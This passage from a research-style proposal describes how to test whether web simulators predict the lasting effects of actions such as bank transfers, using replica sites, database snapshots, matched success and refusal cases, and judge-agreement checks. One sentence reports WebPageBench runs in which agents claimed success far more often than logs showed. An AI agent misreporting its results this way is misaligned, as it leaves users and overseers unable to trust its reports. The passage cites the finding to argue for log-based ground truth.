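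Replica websites differ in what data a tester can read. Garg, Caples and colleagues built the 11 replicas in *REAL* (2025), which imitate shops, travel sites and other popular services. To check tasks that change something, they compare the browser's local storage before and after the task, so the record that stands in for the server's is kept in the browser. This is good enough for many tests if someone writes correct rules for which differences count. *WAREX* (2025) used a language model to evaluate *REAL*'s tasks because it judged the model more accurate than the fixed check of local storage.

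*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks and added checks of server state for the tasks that change it. According to ServiceNow's documentation, these checks use network events instead of page content, so they keep working when a page's layout changes. However, a request shows only what the browser sent, so a tester still needs the database to know what the site did.

Android emulators give similar access to files, clipboard contents and playlists, which is how *The GUI Is Not the State* obtained its hidden states. An app that stores its important records on a company's servers would be much harder to test this way, because the emulator controls only the phone.

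The main weakness of copies is coverage, and building more of them doesn't fully solve it. *WebHarbor* (2026) uses coding agents and human reviewers to copy the 15 sites of WebVoyager, a live-web benchmark, but builds only the functions its target tasks need. If no task involves a declined card, the copy may have no rule for declining one. *WebAnything* (2026) found evidence of discrepancies in 39 pairs of copies and originals across 22 sites, and warns that a builder's own checks can miss them.

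Using a real business platform avoids some of these problems. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) rates WorkArena, a benchmark on ServiceNow's platform, as realistic because it uses the unmodified product, but adds that it lacks a reliable reset. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) partly addresses this by creating nine tables on a live ServiceNow installation and filling them with the same records before every run. Its 25 hidden rules can turn one edit into a chain of changes elsewhere.

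The platform also keeps an audit log. According to *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026), the log lists every changed field with its old and new values, the time and the person responsible. This record is close to ideal for scoring a lasting change. The paper notes that access rules can silently block an action or alter its effect, so the page alone may not show that a record stayed the same.

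### Sites that keep their state in code

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, divide a site's state into a part that ordinary code controls, $S^\phi$, and a part that a language model writes, $S^\psi$. The code runs first:

$$S^\phi_{t+1} = f_{\text{code}}(S^\phi_t, a_t), \qquad S^\psi_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S^\phi_{t+1})$$

The language model $\pi_\theta$ describes the result of action $a_t$ after the code has fixed it. If the code forbids spending more than an account holds, the refusal is certain and a tester can look up the reason. But the developer wrote that rule, and many of Feng and colleagues' examples are invented galaxies and games. An exact outcome at an invented bank isn't evidence about what a real bank would do.

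*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* stores the difference in state after each accepted write and logs each rejected one. A rejection means that a model proposed an invalid write, so it shouldn't be read as a site refusing a user's request. *WebPageBench* (2026) takes a simpler approach, using mock sites that log a typed event for every action. A payment event, for example, could contain the amount and the recipient. In its runs, agents claimed success far more often than the logs showed it, which is a good reason not to take ground truth from an agent's own report.

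### Labelling actions by their effect

None of these sources is sufficient alone, but parts of them could be combined into a separate test of consequential actions. The proposed test, described from here on, would use resettable copies for most cases and live recordings to check the copies.

The tester first has to find the consequential actions. Dihan and colleagues provide a cheap starting point in WebOperator, whose check before an action applies these rules in order:

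1. If the user isn't logged in, the action counts as safe.
2. A click on anything other than a button counts as safe.
3. A click on a button counts as safe if its label suggests navigation or a passing action, such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export".
4. It also counts as safe if the button has a pop-up or is disabled.
5. Any other button click counts as potentially destructive, and so does filling in a field and pressing Enter.
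6. Everything else counts as safe.

After the action, WebOperator applies its second check, which goes by the type of network request.

These rules suit an agent that needs a quick warning, but a test set built with them would miss some actions. Guests can place orders on many shops without logging in, and some sites delete an item when the user clicks a plain link. The published 37% confirmation rate covers only actions that the first check flagged, so it doesn't measure how many destructive actions the check missed. A tester should therefore also run a random sample of the unflagged actions.

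The network check has the same problem with failed submissions as with the refused bank transfer. Dihan and colleagues describe a WebArena forum where submitting a new post with the address field filled in causes an "Internal Server Error". Only the database would show whether the forum had saved anything.

Once the tester knows what changed, they can try to undo it through the site's ordinary pages. If the important records return to their old values, the action is reversible. A deleted file that the user can restore from a bin would pass this check, but a sent message usually wouldn't. WebGuard's three tiers could serve as a second label, since they also cover harm to other people.

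An action's tier should depend on the most serious effect the action has in any tested situation. Otherwise a refused transfer, which moves no money, would count as benign navigation, and the score for transfers would exclude the cases most likely to show that a simulator predicts success too often.

### Snapshot, act, compare and restore

For each action, the tester saves the state of the site and the browser, performs the action, saves the next page, reads what changed in the database, and restores that state. Restarting a WebArena container resets the site to its original data, so to return to the middle of a session, the tester would have to replay the earlier steps or save a whole virtual machine, as Nguyen and colleagues did for desktop tasks.

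A raw comparison of two databases contains a lot of clutter. The audits in *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark for world models of business systems, cover more than 50 tables, including upload logs, notifications and user sessions. To remove such clutter, the tester can restore the snapshot, open a harmless page such as "Help", and ignore the fields that change there as well. For a successful transfer, the result might look like this:

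| Record | Before "Send 500" | After "Send 500" | Also changes when opening "Help"? | Part of the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | 1,200 | 700 | No | Yes |
| Payment to Anna Berg | None | 500, sent | No | Yes |
| Time of last activity | 10:02 | 10:03 | Yes | No |
| Number of log entries | 8,411 | 8,412 | Yes | No |

Someone should still review the remaining fields, because a new reference number would survive the filter.

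### Matching successes with refusals

The tester can now make several versions of the same transfer by changing only the hidden data. In the first, the account is in order and the bank sends the money. In the second, a pending card purchase holds 900 of the balance, so the bank refuses the transfer. To create the duplicate payment, the tester uses a proxy, a program between the browser and the site, to drop the bank's reply to the first click, and then clicks again.

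*WAREX* uses a proxy to insert errors into the pages that agents see. This wouldn't provide ground truth for a bank's refusal, because the error would come from the proxy rather than the bank's own rules.

StateAliasBench's strict pairs are a good model for these versions, with one change. StateAliasBench rejects or repeats runs in which an action fails. Here the tester would need to discard crashes and timeouts but keep refusals, because the test is meant to cover refusals as well as successes.

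The simulator has enough information to predict the refusal if an earlier page in its history lists the card purchase. Cases where the history doesn't mention the purchase should be scored separately, because the simulator has no information about how often the tester chose to include a refusal.

### Scoring the bank transfer

Each case then has three yes-or-no scores:

- **Visible page:** the predicted page shows the right status, amount, recipient and balance, wherever the real page shows them.
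- **Lasting change:** the simulator's list of changed records matches the database, apart from values that nobody could predict.
- **Later page:** when the agent moves on to the account overview or the list of payments, the rollout shows the right balance and payments.

If a simulator has a readable database, the list of changes can be taken directly from it. A simulator that only generates pages would need an extra prompt asking for the list, and might do badly only because it was never trained to answer such a question. Its lasting-change score should include a note explaining this.

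Suppose that a simulator always predicts success and writes flawless confirmation pages, but every later page shows the account as it was before the click. If the versions of each action are equally common, its scores follow directly from that description:

| Tier | Action | Versions | Visible page | Lasting change | Later page | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign navigation | Open "Help" | Always works | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
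| Reversible | Save a new payee | Accepted, refused | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Irreversible | Click "Send 500" | Accepted, refused, duplicate | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

After an accepted payment, the simulator predicts the confirmation page correctly but still shows 1,200 on the overview. After a refused payment, it gets the confirmation page wrong, and the overview is right only because nothing changed. Every consequential case contains at least one error. The three separate averages don't show this, so the test should also report the last column.

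### Where the proposal could fail

People will disagree about some labels even when they can see the database. Opening a message may mark it as read and notify the sender. That is a lasting change visible to someone else, yet most people would call it navigation. A user can repost a deleted forum post, but the replies may be gone. Two people should label each action independently and publish how often they agree. Reporting the scores with and without the disputed cases would show whether the disagreements affect the results.

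The shortage of sites is a harder problem, because hundreds of transfers on one copied bank aren't independent cases. A standard correction for grouped data gives the number of independent cases that they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $m$ is the number per site, and $\rho$ measures how similar the simulator's results are within a site. For example, if $\rho = 0.1$, 300 cases are equivalent to about 43 independent cases when spread over 5 sites, 103 over 15 sites, and 271 over 144 sites. So ClawBench's supporters have a strong argument for using a variety of sites, even though their own method can't supply the reply. With a limited budget, a tester would learn more from a few transfers on each of many copies than from hundreds on one.

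Some effects also happen after the database comparison. A scheduled payment leaves the account days later, and on ServiceNow a timer can escalate a neglected task. The first comparison may still show the scheduled payment or the timer as a new record. To see the final effect, the tester can move the copy's clock forward and compare again. *The GUI Is Not the State* uses a controlled clock like this for its phone timers. A copied site may need more work, because every program it relies on has to use the same clock.

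A good score on copies might not transfer to real sites. Even two installations of the same business software can respond differently, because each organisation sets its own approval and access rules. Testers can partly check a copy against the live site using ClawBench-style recordings. If the live site requires a confirmation that the copy omits, or sends different fields in the final request, the tester should repair the copy or drop the case. Even if the two sites match up to that request, they might respond to it differently.

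A program can score the records, but a judge model may still have to read pages with unusual wording. An overall agreement rate is a poor guide to that judge's reliability. *WebForge* cites a study in which GPT-4o agreed with people on only 68% of agent runs. Zhang and colleagues report much higher agreement for their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which matched human verdicts on 93% of runs by the same model and 85% of runs by GPT-5.4.

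The second figure makes the judge look more reliable than it was. On GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the judge passed 10, the human reviewer passed 13, and their verdicts differed on 23. Since 10 and 13 add up to 23, the published percentages imply that the two never passed the same run. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewer more often, on 140 runs (91.5%). On Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, where passes were common, the judge passed 51 and the reviewer passed 53, and the same arithmetic gives 47 runs that both passed.

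The same thing could happen with rare refusals in a simulator test, so people would need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts in every tier, counting accepted and refused actions separately.
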